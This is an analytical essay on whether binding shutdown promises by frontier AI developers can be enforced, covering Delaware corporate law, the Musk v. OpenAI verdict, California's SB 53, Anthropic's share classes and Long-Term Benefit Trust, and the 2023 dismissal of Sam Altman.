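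A company can also remove any of these clauses. Section 242 of Delaware's General Corporation Law lets a company change its purposes, powers or duration if the board proposes the change and the holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock approve it. Dissolution requires the same majority, so stockholders with enough votes to close the company could instead delete the clause requiring it to close, even after the testers had reported. A majority can also give up PBC status, which required two-thirds of the stock until 2020.

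Stockholders cannot amend the certificate without the board, so directors who believe in the shutdown clause can protect it for as long as they keep their seats. The certificate can also require a larger vote, such as 80 per cent, to change the clause, and section 242(b)(4) then prevents a smaller majority from first removing that requirement. In a nonprofit, a majority of the directors can amend the certificate alone unless it gives members a say. So although a nonprofit's board can close the organisation most easily, it can also most easily withdraw a promise to do so, subject to the attorney general's supervision.

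### What *Musk v. OpenAI* decided

The best-known attempt to hold an AI developer to its founding promises ended on 18 May 2026 without a ruling on whether OpenAI had broken them. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015 and gave it about $38 million, claimed that his gifts had created a charitable trust, meaning property that its holders must use for a charitable purpose. He said he had given the money on the terms that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source. He alleged that Altman and Brockman had breached the trust by building a closed, profit-seeking business and had unjustly enriched themselves.

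Musk had some striking evidence. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the January 2026 decision that sent the case to trial, quotes founding documents that said OpenAI would not exist for anyone's private gain. In September 2017, Musk threatened to stop giving money unless his co-founders committed to the nonprofit, and Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about it. Brockman gave similar assurances. In November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" (a b-corp is a for-profit company with a social purpose). After creating a for-profit arm in 2019, OpenAI moved all its employees and substantially all its intellectual property there.

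OpenAI answered that Musk had attached no conditions to his money. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers also said he had supported a for-profit arm himself and was suing to hurt a competitor of his own company, xAI.

In March 2025 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to block OpenAI's restructuring because whether a charitable trust existed was "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. But she indicated that the balance would favour Musk if a trust did exist, Fortune (2025) reported. In her January order she accepted that California law lets a donor, not only the Attorney General, sue to enforce a charitable trust. She also rejected the idea that a gift must carry special conditions when the donor's purpose already matches the organisation's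 mission. For example, a gift to a hospital for medical research can create a trust even if the hospital already does medical research.

The jury never reached the question of who was at fault. After a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. According to FindLaw, he had three years to bring the claim for breach of trust and two for unjust enrichment. Since he sued in August 2024, the first claim failed if he knew, or should have known, of the alleged breach before August 2021. The verdict form told jurors to skip the questions about fault if they found the claims late, according to the litigation site Exlitem. The jury was only advisory, but the judge agreed with it and dismissed both claims as untimely.

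After the verdict, each side asserted something the jury had not decided. The Daily Journal reports that OpenAI's lawyer said the jury had found Musk's accounts to be "stories, not facts". Musk insisted that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity and that the only question was when, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, according to Fortune (2026).

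The case offers limited help to people who want to enforce a mission. The ruling on donors would help someone who gave money to a charity for a stated purpose, but not Anthropic's investors, who bought shares in a company that has never been a charity. The deadline for suing is a risk for any plaintiff, because a company can abandon a promise in small steps, and the time limit may start with an early step, before there is clear proof. Musk asked the court to return up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman, and dismantle the for-profit business. With those remedies, the nonprofit could still have built AI, because none of the promises he relied on was a promise to stop.

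### Laws against deception

A broken promise can also be a false statement, and laws against those protect people to whom directors owe no special duty. Under the California fraud law that the judge applied in her January order, someone who makes a promise without intending to keep it has misrepresented a fact. A developer that announced a shutdown commitment its leaders had privately agreed to ignore could be liable to people who relied on it and lost something as a result. It would not be liable under this law if its leaders meant the promise and later changed their minds. Proving which happened is usually hard without documents as candid as Brockman's notes.

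Investors can also sue under securities law, which forbids companies to mislead them about matters important to the value of their shares. A company that lists its shares is liable for serious misstatements in its registration statement, even if it did not intend to deceive anyone. But courts often treat broad ethical statements as aspirations that no reasonable investor would rely on. In a 2017 case against Hewlett-Packard, the Ninth Circuit held that the chief executive's violation of the company's code of ethics did not make the code a false statement.

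A precise shutdown clause would be harder to dismiss as an aspiration. But investors can normally recover only what the deception cost them, and a company may be worth more because it ignored a promise to close. Investors would have a stronger case if the company had hidden the clause and then obeyed it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission can sue without showing that investors lost money, but its job is to protect investors.

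The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and has long treated companies' published privacy policies as promises they must keep. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry into possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards, and Axios reported that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The inquiry shows that a developer's statements about safety can lead to a federal investigation. A case about a shutdown promise would be more difficult, because the FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to customers' decisions, and few people choose a chatbot because its developer might one day shut down.

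California has gone further with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. These developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks or about their compliance. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. But the law also protects employees who report certain dangers, and employees are the people most likely to know that a trigger has occurred.

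SB 53 makes a developer's voluntary promises legally binding only if they are in its framework, and the law does not require the framework to include a promise to pause or close. A company can therefore choose which promises the state may enforce. When the law took effect, for example, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Finally, a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would not shut down to avoid a $1 million fine.

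All these laws share a weakness as ways to enforce a shutdown. They require a company's words to match its conduct, and changing the words is far easier than shutting down. A developer that fears a lawsuit may promise less, or promise it more vaguely.

### How far is "unenforceable" right?

If a company only promised on its website to shut down, no member of the public could get a court order forcing it to close, and a regulator could at most punish it for misleading people. But the law could enforce a clause in the company's certificate of incorporation that takes away its authority to train frontier models when a specified event occurs. A stockholder or Delaware's Attorney General could ask a court to hold the company to that clause.

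The court could also act in time. When Twitter sued Musk in the Court of Chancery in July 2022 to make him complete his purchase, the court scheduled the trial for October. Musk's case against OpenAI, by contrast, took 21 months to reach a verdict, which might be too long if AGI were two years away. The greater danger is that the board and a majority of the stockholders would vote to delete the clause before the trial began. Whether a shutdown promise can bind a developer therefore depends more on who controls those votes than on the courts.

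## Who could close OpenAI or Anthropic, and who could stop them?

In most companies, the stockholders who elect the board would lose their money if the board closed the business. OpenAI and Anthropic have partly separated these roles. A nonprofit chooses all of OpenAI's directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which has no financial stake, chooses a majority of Anthropic's. Each could appoint directors willing to end frontier training at its company. Dissolving either company would be harder because Delaware law also requires a stockholder vote, and other stockholders hold most of the votes at both companies.

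### OpenAI's agreement with two attorneys general

OpenAI's present structure dates from October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware let it restructure on certain conditions. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has a 26 per cent stake in the PBC that does the AI work, and it can appoint and remove all the PBC's directors, as Stokel-Walker reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). For a shutdown, the power over directors matters far more than the shares, because the Foundation could replace the directors if the PBC's board refused to stop work that the Foundation considered too dangerous.

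Another condition is that the PBC's board may consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. If the board ended training for safety reasons and an investor sued because it had ignored profit, the investor would be objecting to something that OpenAI's certificate of incorporation requires.

This protection is strongest if OpenAI stops because it cannot control its own model. If it stopped to help a rival under the stop-and-assist clause, investors could argue that the board had made a business decision rather than a safety one. The clause would give the directors little legal help, because it is in the published Charter but not in the certificate.

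The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the more direct power to halt a model's release, even if Altman, or someone he designates, has judged the model safe enough. They normally make that decision after an internal group assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards. The committee's power does not cover training, so it could block one model after another while OpenAI went on training new ones and using them inside the company.

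A bigger weakness is that many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the PBC's board, so they might have to dismiss themselves. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with this overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still prefers the settlement to earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants.

OpenAI has taken some steps to reduce the overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. The main change since the restructuring came in September 2026, when the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who was one of the LTBT's first trustees, and he attends the PBC's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Kolter and Christiano can argue for a shutdown, but they cannot outvote the directors who sit on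 both boards.

### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. A day later, Anthropic (2026) announced that the share sale had closed. Investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. The voting structure in the S-1 was due to take effect with the sale. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that this structure has five classes of stock, only one of which the public could buy.

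| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits or sale proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes, including the election of three directors | None |
| T | The LTBT (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
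| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A |

The Class F share separates the founders' control from their wealth. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their Anthropic equity, and they would keep the same control even after giving away 98 per cent. New stock cannot dilute their control. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September that the company was asking its existing stockholders to approve the arrangement.

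If no majority of the founders agrees on how to use the Class F share, its votes divide in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. This cannot happen while all seven founders vote yes or no, because one side must have at least four. It could happen if one founder abstained or had left and the other six split evenly. The share lapses once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

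After Anthropic's Class F share lapses, its directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Hostile stockholders would then need longer to replace even the directors they were entitled to elect. The trust's Class T share has no expiry date, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone.

On the cover of its S-1, Anthropic says only that employees' Class E votes cover "certain limited matters". Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that employees who leave for a competitor lose this stock, so they would lose the votes too. The votes could matter a great deal in a dispute about closing, because they may give employees some power over the trust.

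### Can anyone overrule the trust?

Accounts of how the trust can lose its power differ, partly because Anthropic has changed the rules.

In October 2023, when Anthropic's lawyers first described the trust, a large enough majority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent. Some earlier reports put this majority at 85 per cent. The certificate of incorporation that was public in 2024 also required three-quarters of the directors to approve any change, which would have given the trust's directors a veto once they held a majority of the board.

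Anthropic amended the certificate in September 2026 to prepare for the share sale. In a 7 October post, loops found nothing in the new version that let other stockholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several classes of stock. loops presumed that the agreement governing the trust gave stockholders some way to end it, and expected Anthropic to amend the certificate again just before the sale.

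Mowshowitz, who read Anthropic's S-1 filing, concluded on 28 October that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. His account is the best guide to the current situation because it is the only one of the three that covers the structure after the sale. It also suggests a purpose for at least some of the Class E votes.

The trust agreement was private until the same filing. Rijo lists "the trust and founder agreements" among the S-1's 33 exhibits. The share of employees the founders need and the decisions they can reverse depend on the terms of these agreements and the new certificate.

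If Mowshowitz is right, the main threat to the trust now comes from the founders and employees, whose work it is supposed to check. In 2023 critics worried that investors would abolish the trust to protect their money. Now Amazon, Google and the public could not abolish it without the founders, who hold a majority of the general votes. But the founders could abolish it if enough employees agreed.

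The company and its stockholders also have less dramatic ways to influence the trust. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors in consultation with the company (Anthropic, 2026). Under the original design, the company, or a group of stockholders that had held enough of its stock for long enough, could sue to enforce the terms of the trust. Morley and colleagues wrote that the trustees must use their powers to make sure that Anthropic combines its pursuit of profit with its mission of developing and maintaining advanced AI. A stockholder might argue that trustees who chose directors to close the company were abandoning both.

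Anthropic has also considered what would happen if someone else obtained the Class T share. According to KSL, the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit would still bind the directors even if the new holder had no commitment to the mission. But those provisions would allow the directors to continue frontier work, so they would not protect a decision to stop.

### The case against the trust, and the replies

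*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the website AI Lab Watch, made the best-known criticism of the trust. Stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and Anthropic had not published the details, so it had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In a later note on the post, the author was encouraged that the trust would soon elect three of what were then five directors, but still worried about investors' power over it.

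Shortly before the share sale, on 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still called the trust opaque and noted that it could block major decisions under terms Anthropic had not disclosed. Anthropic filed the trust agreement four days later, so this criticism is now much weaker, though it still applies to the trustees' conduct. loops observed that the trust did not have to make any public filings, so outsiders may never learn whether the trustees have discussed closing the company or what would persuade them to.

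Other critics doubt that the trustees are the right people to make such a decision. In October 2026, the chair was Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the government on national security. The fifth seat was empty. None of the four is best known for work on AI safety, and Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar complaint about at least one of the directors the trust has chosen.

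This is a serious problem, because a decision to close would probably depend on disputed technical evidence, and most of the experts who understood it best would work for Anthropic. But trustees with established careers elsewhere have less to lose from closing an AI company than most AI researchers do.

The trust has also been slow to use its power. Jay Kreps resigned from the board in May 2026, and by 7 October the trustees had not filled the seat, according to loops. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. Under the certificate in force at the time, the chief executive, Amodei, could break a tie, so the trust's directors no longer had enough votes to overrule him.

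The share sale has raised a newer worry. In *What should I say publicly about accountability*, a business ethics professor calls the trust the best mechanism left for holding a frontier developer's leaders to their mission. The professor describes this as faint praise and fears that the founders' control could surpass the trust's. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, also expects the share sale to put growing pressure on the structure.

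In Anthropic's defence, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted its directors to have the right incentives when their decisions would have consequences "far beyond Anthropic". A decision to close would have such consequences. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, so they can weigh the public's interests alongside those of stockholders. In the S-1, Anthropic describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and says it planned for the possible loss of the Class T share in order to keep some flexibility. It declined to comment to Reuters on the arrangements.

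Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called relying on five people "a gamble of sorts" on their character. If the founders wanted to shut the company down, having friendly trustees would help. If they did not, the trustees would have to oppose people who had helped choose the first trustees and who might be able to overrule them with the employees' support.

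### Ending frontier training

Suppose that in 2027 independent testers tell OpenAI and Anthropic that nobody can reliably control their newest models, and that some directors at each company want to end frontier training permanently.

A majority of the PBC's board could decide to close OpenAI, and the board could not lawfully weigh lost profits when deciding a question of safety. The Foundation could replace the board for refusing to close the company or for voting to do so, which gives the Foundation's directors final authority within the company. Investors could not elect a different board or order the existing one to resume training.

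The attorneys general might take an interest, because ending frontier work would greatly reduce the value of the Foundation's 26 per cent stake, a charitable asset. But the Foundation's directors could answer that its purpose is to benefit humanity rather than to preserve its investments. They would be in far more trouble if they had ignored the testers' report.

Altman would have only one vote as a director, and the board could dismiss him if he refused to carry out its decision. The nonprofit's board dismissed him for other reasons in November 2023. He was back within four days, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The Foundation's formal powers are stronger now, but nobody has tested whether it could use them against the same opposition.

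At Anthropic, ending frontier training would take four votes on a full board of seven. The four directors chosen by the trust could provide those votes, and the trust could replace any who hesitated. Frazier did not recall seeing a rule in the prospectus that explicitly gives the board decisions such as whether to release a dangerous model. But under Delaware law the board manages the company's business, so it could still make such decisions.

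The founders control a majority of the general votes but could use them to replace only the other three directors. Public stockholders could do even less. They could sue, but they would probably lose. Their case would be slightly better than that of OpenAI's investors, because Anthropic's board has to weigh stockholders' returns against the danger.

The founders' best response would be to persuade enough employees to help them overrule the trust. The staff could therefore decide whether Anthropic stopped. Their choice is hard to predict because many would own stock and believe in their work, but they would also know more than any outsider about whether the testers were right.

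If the founders wanted to stop and the trust did not, the founders would have at most three votes on the board and would need to win over one of the trust's directors or overrule the trust. In the meantime, Amodei, as chief executive, could probably hold up training, as he did in November 2026, but a board majority that disagreed could replace him.

### Dissolving the company

Suppose both boards have ended frontier training and now want to close their companies for good, perhaps because they fear a later board would resume training.

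OpenAI's directors would need the support of a majority of the outstanding voting stock to dissolve the company. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26 per cent in favour, they would still be just over 24 percentage points short, so holders of about a third of the remaining stock would have to support a proposal that would destroy most of its value. Investors could therefore prevent OpenAI from dissolving, even though they could not make it resume frontier training. If OpenAI's certificate also gives a class of stock a separate vote on dissolution, its holders could also block dissolution.

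The Foundation could still choose to appoint only directors who would sell the existing products, guard the models and train no new ones. As long as it kept to this policy, the effect on the rest of the world would be much the same as a dissolution.

Anthropic might be much easier to dissolve. Its board would first have to propose the dissolution, which the trust's directors could do without the founders if all four seats were filled and all four agreed. The proposal would then go to the stockholders. If dissolution counts as a matter for stockholders generally, a majority of the seven founders could approve it through the Class F share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes, even if every public stockholder opposed it.

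The S-1's cover does not mention a separate class vote on dissolution. The trust could prevent a dissolution through its directors, but it could not approve one as a stockholder because its share has no vote on general matters. Amazon, Google and the other Class N holders would have no vote unless the law required one. Employees would have a veto if dissolution were among the limited matters on which Class E stock votes.

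The trust and the founders could probably close Anthropic together, but neither could do it alone. Someone who replied to Dickens's proposal wanted a developer to secure its ability to shut down before going public. The Class F share largely secures that ability, whether or not Anthropic intended it to.

The arrangement would work less well if the founders disagreed. Suppose that one of them has left, the other six are split three to three, and 60 per cent of the Class A votes go against dissolution. The Class F votes would divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, adding about 30 percentage points to the opposition. The proposal would fail, and the investors would have decided the matter. They would also decide it if the Class F share had lapsed. Anthropic would then be in much the same position as OpenAI, with a mission guardian that could stop the work but could not close the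 company.

The founders' own money might also affect their votes. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. Each would keep about $4 billion of that after the promised donations, so if the company closed, most of the loss would fall on the charities or other causes they meant to support. A founder could sincerely see that as a reason not to close it.

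Creditors have no vote, but they could make a dissolution very hard to complete. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, compared with $131 billion on hand before the share sale. The company might not owe the full amount if it closed, because much of that computing power is for future use and suppliers might be able to sell it to someone else. The chip company Broadcom has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes from Anthropic instead of cash for the rent on its chips. Rijo explains that the notes normally carry 9 per cent interest, which is added to the debt.

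The trust would also have a chance to influence what happened to the models. The September 2026 certificate required Anthropic to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model, which loops read as a way for the trust's directors to prevent the transfer. They might then keep the models from a careless buyer while the board was still winding up the company. But if Anthropic went bankrupt, the trust and the founders might both lose control over who bought the models.

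## Would the promise survive pressure from investors, staff and customers?

A board with the legal power to end frontier work may still fail to do so, because it depends on staff to carry out its decisions and on investors and suppliers to pay for them. OpenAI's directors learned this in November 2023, when they dismissed Sam Altman and had to take him back within days. They were not trying to close the company, but the crisis is the closest there has been to a test of a shutdown promise, because no other frontier developer's board is known to have risked its company's survival for its mission.

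### The dismissal of Sam Altman

A nonprofit board then controlled the for-profit company that employed OpenAI's staff, and its investors knew the terms. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, quote a notice that every investor received. In it, OpenAI advised them to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" and said its mission came before any duty to make a profit.

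On the morning of 17 November the board had six members: Altman, the chair Greg Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. At noon everyone except Brockman joined a video call, where Altman learned he had lost his job and his board seat. The board announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft, which held 49 per cent of the for-profit company, had only a few minutes' notice of the announcement.

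Microsoft publicly promised to keep working with OpenAI and privately pressed for Altman's return. Other investors, led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, also pressed for his return. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director reportedly replied that "the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission". This was legally defensible, since a nonprofit's directors owe their duty to its purpose, but it did not calm the staff.

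On 19 November the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told employees that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues would join it to lead a new AI research team. The next day 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who had taken part in the dismissal and now said publicly that he regretted his part in it. By 22 November the board had given way and Altman was chief executive again. D'Angelo was the only old director still on the board, and Microsoft had gained the right to appoint an observer.

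Early press accounts described Altman's dismissal as a clash between directors who feared AI and executives who wanted to sell it faster, and Fried and Reiter also think safety was at least part of the reason. But at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, former directors testified that Altman had misled them, according to Gioino's Fortune article *Harvard Law: Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026). That is close to the reason the board gave on the day it dismissed him. The two explanations overlap, because directors who cannot trust their chief executive's account of the company cannot supervise its safety either. Still, the testimony makes it harder to describe the crisis as an attempt to sacrifice a business for humanity's sake. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 article in the Harvard Law Review, had already quoted Toner as saying that the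 aim was "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission".

### Why a closure would be different

The employees' threat to leave worked because the directors wanted OpenAI to survive without Altman, and it would have been useless to them without employees. A board that meant to close the company would have less to fear from a walkout, since it would be planning to let everyone go anyway.

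However, if the directors had closed OpenAI that week, most of its researchers might soon have been doing the same work for Microsoft, which had no duty to humanity. Microsoft was offering to hire the whole workforce, along with OpenAI's old chief executive, and it already had a licence to some of the company's technology. Opponents of closing usually argue that rivals would gradually fill the gap, but here Microsoft was ready to fill it almost at once. A board can keep its models and chips away from a rival, but it can hardly prevent its staff from using what they know in a new job. The crisis therefore gives more reason to doubt that a closure would achieve much than to doubt that a determined board could order one.

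The directors also gave only a brief, general reason for their decision and published no evidence for it. Employees might react differently if independent testers had found a danger that the company had named years earlier, and if the employees had known about the promise to shut down when they took their jobs. But advance notice may have little effect when people stand to lose a lot of money. OpenAI had advised its investors in writing to think of their money almost as a gift, and some of them still campaigned to reverse the board's decision.

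### The Ben & Jerry's case

Critics usually expect mission guardians to do too little, because guardians need investors' money and employees' goodwill. Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, argue that guardians may also do too much, because nobody can remove them and they gain nothing personally by succeeding. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with self-appointed guardians whose mission might conflict sharply with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

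When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let an independent board look after the brand and its social mission. Nine of the 11 directors chose their own successors. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled the money and operations. For two decades the two sides kept their disputes private. The board says that in 2008 it talked Unilever out of closing a factory in Vermont.

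In July 2021 the board announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. The directors objected to sales in the occupied Palestinian territories, and Israeli law did not let the licensee stop selling there while still selling in Israel. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever securities. Unilever's market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion. The company had also published disappointing results, so the board's decision can't have caused all of the loss.

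In June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit with the licensee by giving him the right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely. The directors had achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in 2025, and the new parent company introduced term limits and a code of conduct for the board. By early 2026 all the independent directors had gone, and they were challenging the changes in court.

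Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because the guardians harmed investors and set back their own mission. They see the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman stayed while Sutskever and Murati, whom they count among its most safety-minded researchers, eventually left to found competing companies.

Ben & Jerry's is a weaker precedent than it first appears. The directors were responsible for the mission but had no authority over the staff, the assets or even the website. When they decided to announce the end of the licence, the chief executive added a promise that the company would stay in Israel. Unilever controlled the Israeli business and could then give it away, so the directors could not carry out what they had announced. One could reasonably conclude that a guardian that might have to close a company needs more power over the company's assets, whereas Fried and Reiter conclude that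 guardians should have less power over investors.

The evidence is also very limited. Two of the three companies had a crisis, and Fried and Reiter accept that such an arrangement might work indefinitely somewhere else. The group is small partly because of how they define it. They leave out the clothing company Patagonia, which has a mission guardian but no outside investors, and the chocolate maker Hershey, whose controlling trust uses its share of the profits to pay for a school and so has much the same interests as other stockholders. They say only that OpenAI "may well" have become less safe, and nobody can know how safe it would have been if the directors had left Altman in place. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

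### Would investors allow a closure?

Fried and Reiter prefer the original design of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, under which a large enough majority of stockholders could remove the trust's power. They call this a "kill switch" and expect it to work mainly as a deterrent, because trustees who know that investors can dismiss them will avoid provoking those investors. Fried told Gioino that the trustees can push the company in a certain direction, "but they can't go too far".

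Closing a profitable company is about the most extreme step a guardian can take. Fried and Reiter argue that investors would probably leave the trust alone if humanity were really in danger, because most of them would not object to protecting it, and the rest might fear public criticism or government intervention. This is plausible if the danger is obvious, but a board would ideally close the company before a catastrophe, when the evidence was still in dispute. An investor who put the chance of disaster at one in ten would also believe there was a nine in ten chance that closing the company would destroy the investment for nothing. Some investors would accept closure on those odds, but a majority might not.

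A guardian whom investors can remove may therefore be able to delay a product or insist on more tests, but not to end the business. Fried and Reiter acknowledge part of this problem, writing that the switch makes Anthropic's guardians more likely to do too little. No one has tested the switch. Fried told Gioino that other companies might copy the structure if it worked for 10 or 15 years.

Investors no longer seem able to overrule the trust, but the founders apparently can if enough employees join them. In a vote on shutting down, most of those employees would have their own jobs and shares at stake.

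### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" in 2017 for the tendency of publicly traded companies to give up their social commitments over time, even when many stockholders share those commitments. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the process begins when a bidder offers stockholders a high price because it plans to make the company more profitable and more harmful. Each stockholder weighs the money against the harm, but counts the harm only to the extent that they feel responsible for it.

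Suppose a shareholder owns 100 shares and would gain $10 on each by selling to a takeover bidder. She thinks the takeover would do $1 million of damage to society, but there is only one chance in 100,000 that her shares will decide the outcome. The expected damage from her selling is therefore only $10, against a gain of $1,000, so she sells. Other shareholders reason the same way, and the bidder wins. Directors who want to keep their jobs expect this and drop the costly commitments before any bidder appears. Many directors also believe the law requires them to maximise profit, which leads them to drop such commitments even without the threat of a takeover.

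The usual remedy is to take power away from stockholders, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. The Harvard Law Review article mainly argues that they protected themselves against the wrong people. AI companies need scarce researchers and enormous computing power, and they pay for both partly with shares in their future profits. This creates "superstakeholders", the article's term for employees and suppliers who have a large financial stake and whom the company cannot replace. They can put pressure on the company without a vote by threatening to leave or withhold their services. In November 2023 OpenAI's investors had no power to dismiss the board, but employees with equity and Microsoft, which was both an investor and a supplier, together forced the directors out.

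The article also points out that outsiders' power to enforce the terms of Anthropic's trust is biased against caution. Stockholders may sue trustees whose caution costs them money, but have no reason to sue trustees who allow a profitable risk.

Events since early 2025 partly support the theory. OpenAI had limited its investors' profits to at most 100 times their investment. According to Fried and Reiter, the Japanese investment group SoftBank made new funding conditional on the removal of the cap, and OpenAI removed it in its 2025 restructuring. OpenAI had also planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business, but dropped the plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Nonprofit control, the commitment that survived, was the one state officials were willing to defend. It may come under pressure again. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure made it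 hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change their agreement.

The nonprofit's directors may feel a milder form of the same pressure. OpenAI's profits increase the value of the Foundation's stake, and the directors decide which causes the Foundation supports. Fried and Reiter think this could make them less willing to give up profit, even though they would be giving the money away.

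Anthropic's record is more mixed. It dropped its promise to pause, which fits the theory, although the reason it gave was competition rather than pressure from its own investors or staff. But it has also lost a powerful customer over a principle. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, that an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It was still fighting the designation when it filed its S-1 in October. Anthropic accepted this loss even though its staff and suppliers held large stakes in its success, but the dispute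 did not threaten the whole value of their shares, as a closure would.

The OpenAI letter is also weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. The 700 employees who signed had money at stake, but they may also have been loyal to Altman, afraid for their jobs or unwilling to be the only one on their team not to sign. Some of those motives would also lead employees to oppose a closure, but a respected chief executive who supported closing might persuade many of them to accept it.

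### What Anthropic has promised its suppliers

Many more people now have an interest in keeping a frontier developer open. In an amended S-1 filed on 2 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion in commitments to buy or rent computing power and related services, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion and its operating loss was $567 million.

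Eight days later another amendment raised the total to $900.9 billion, with some payments due as late as 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026, slightly more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. At that rate, roughly $8 billion comes due in six weeks, the length of the training delay that Amodei announced in November. Anthropic could still use the computers to serve customers and do other research during the delay, so it did not waste all of that money. But a developer that stopped training permanently would still have to find a use for the computers it had agreed to pay for.

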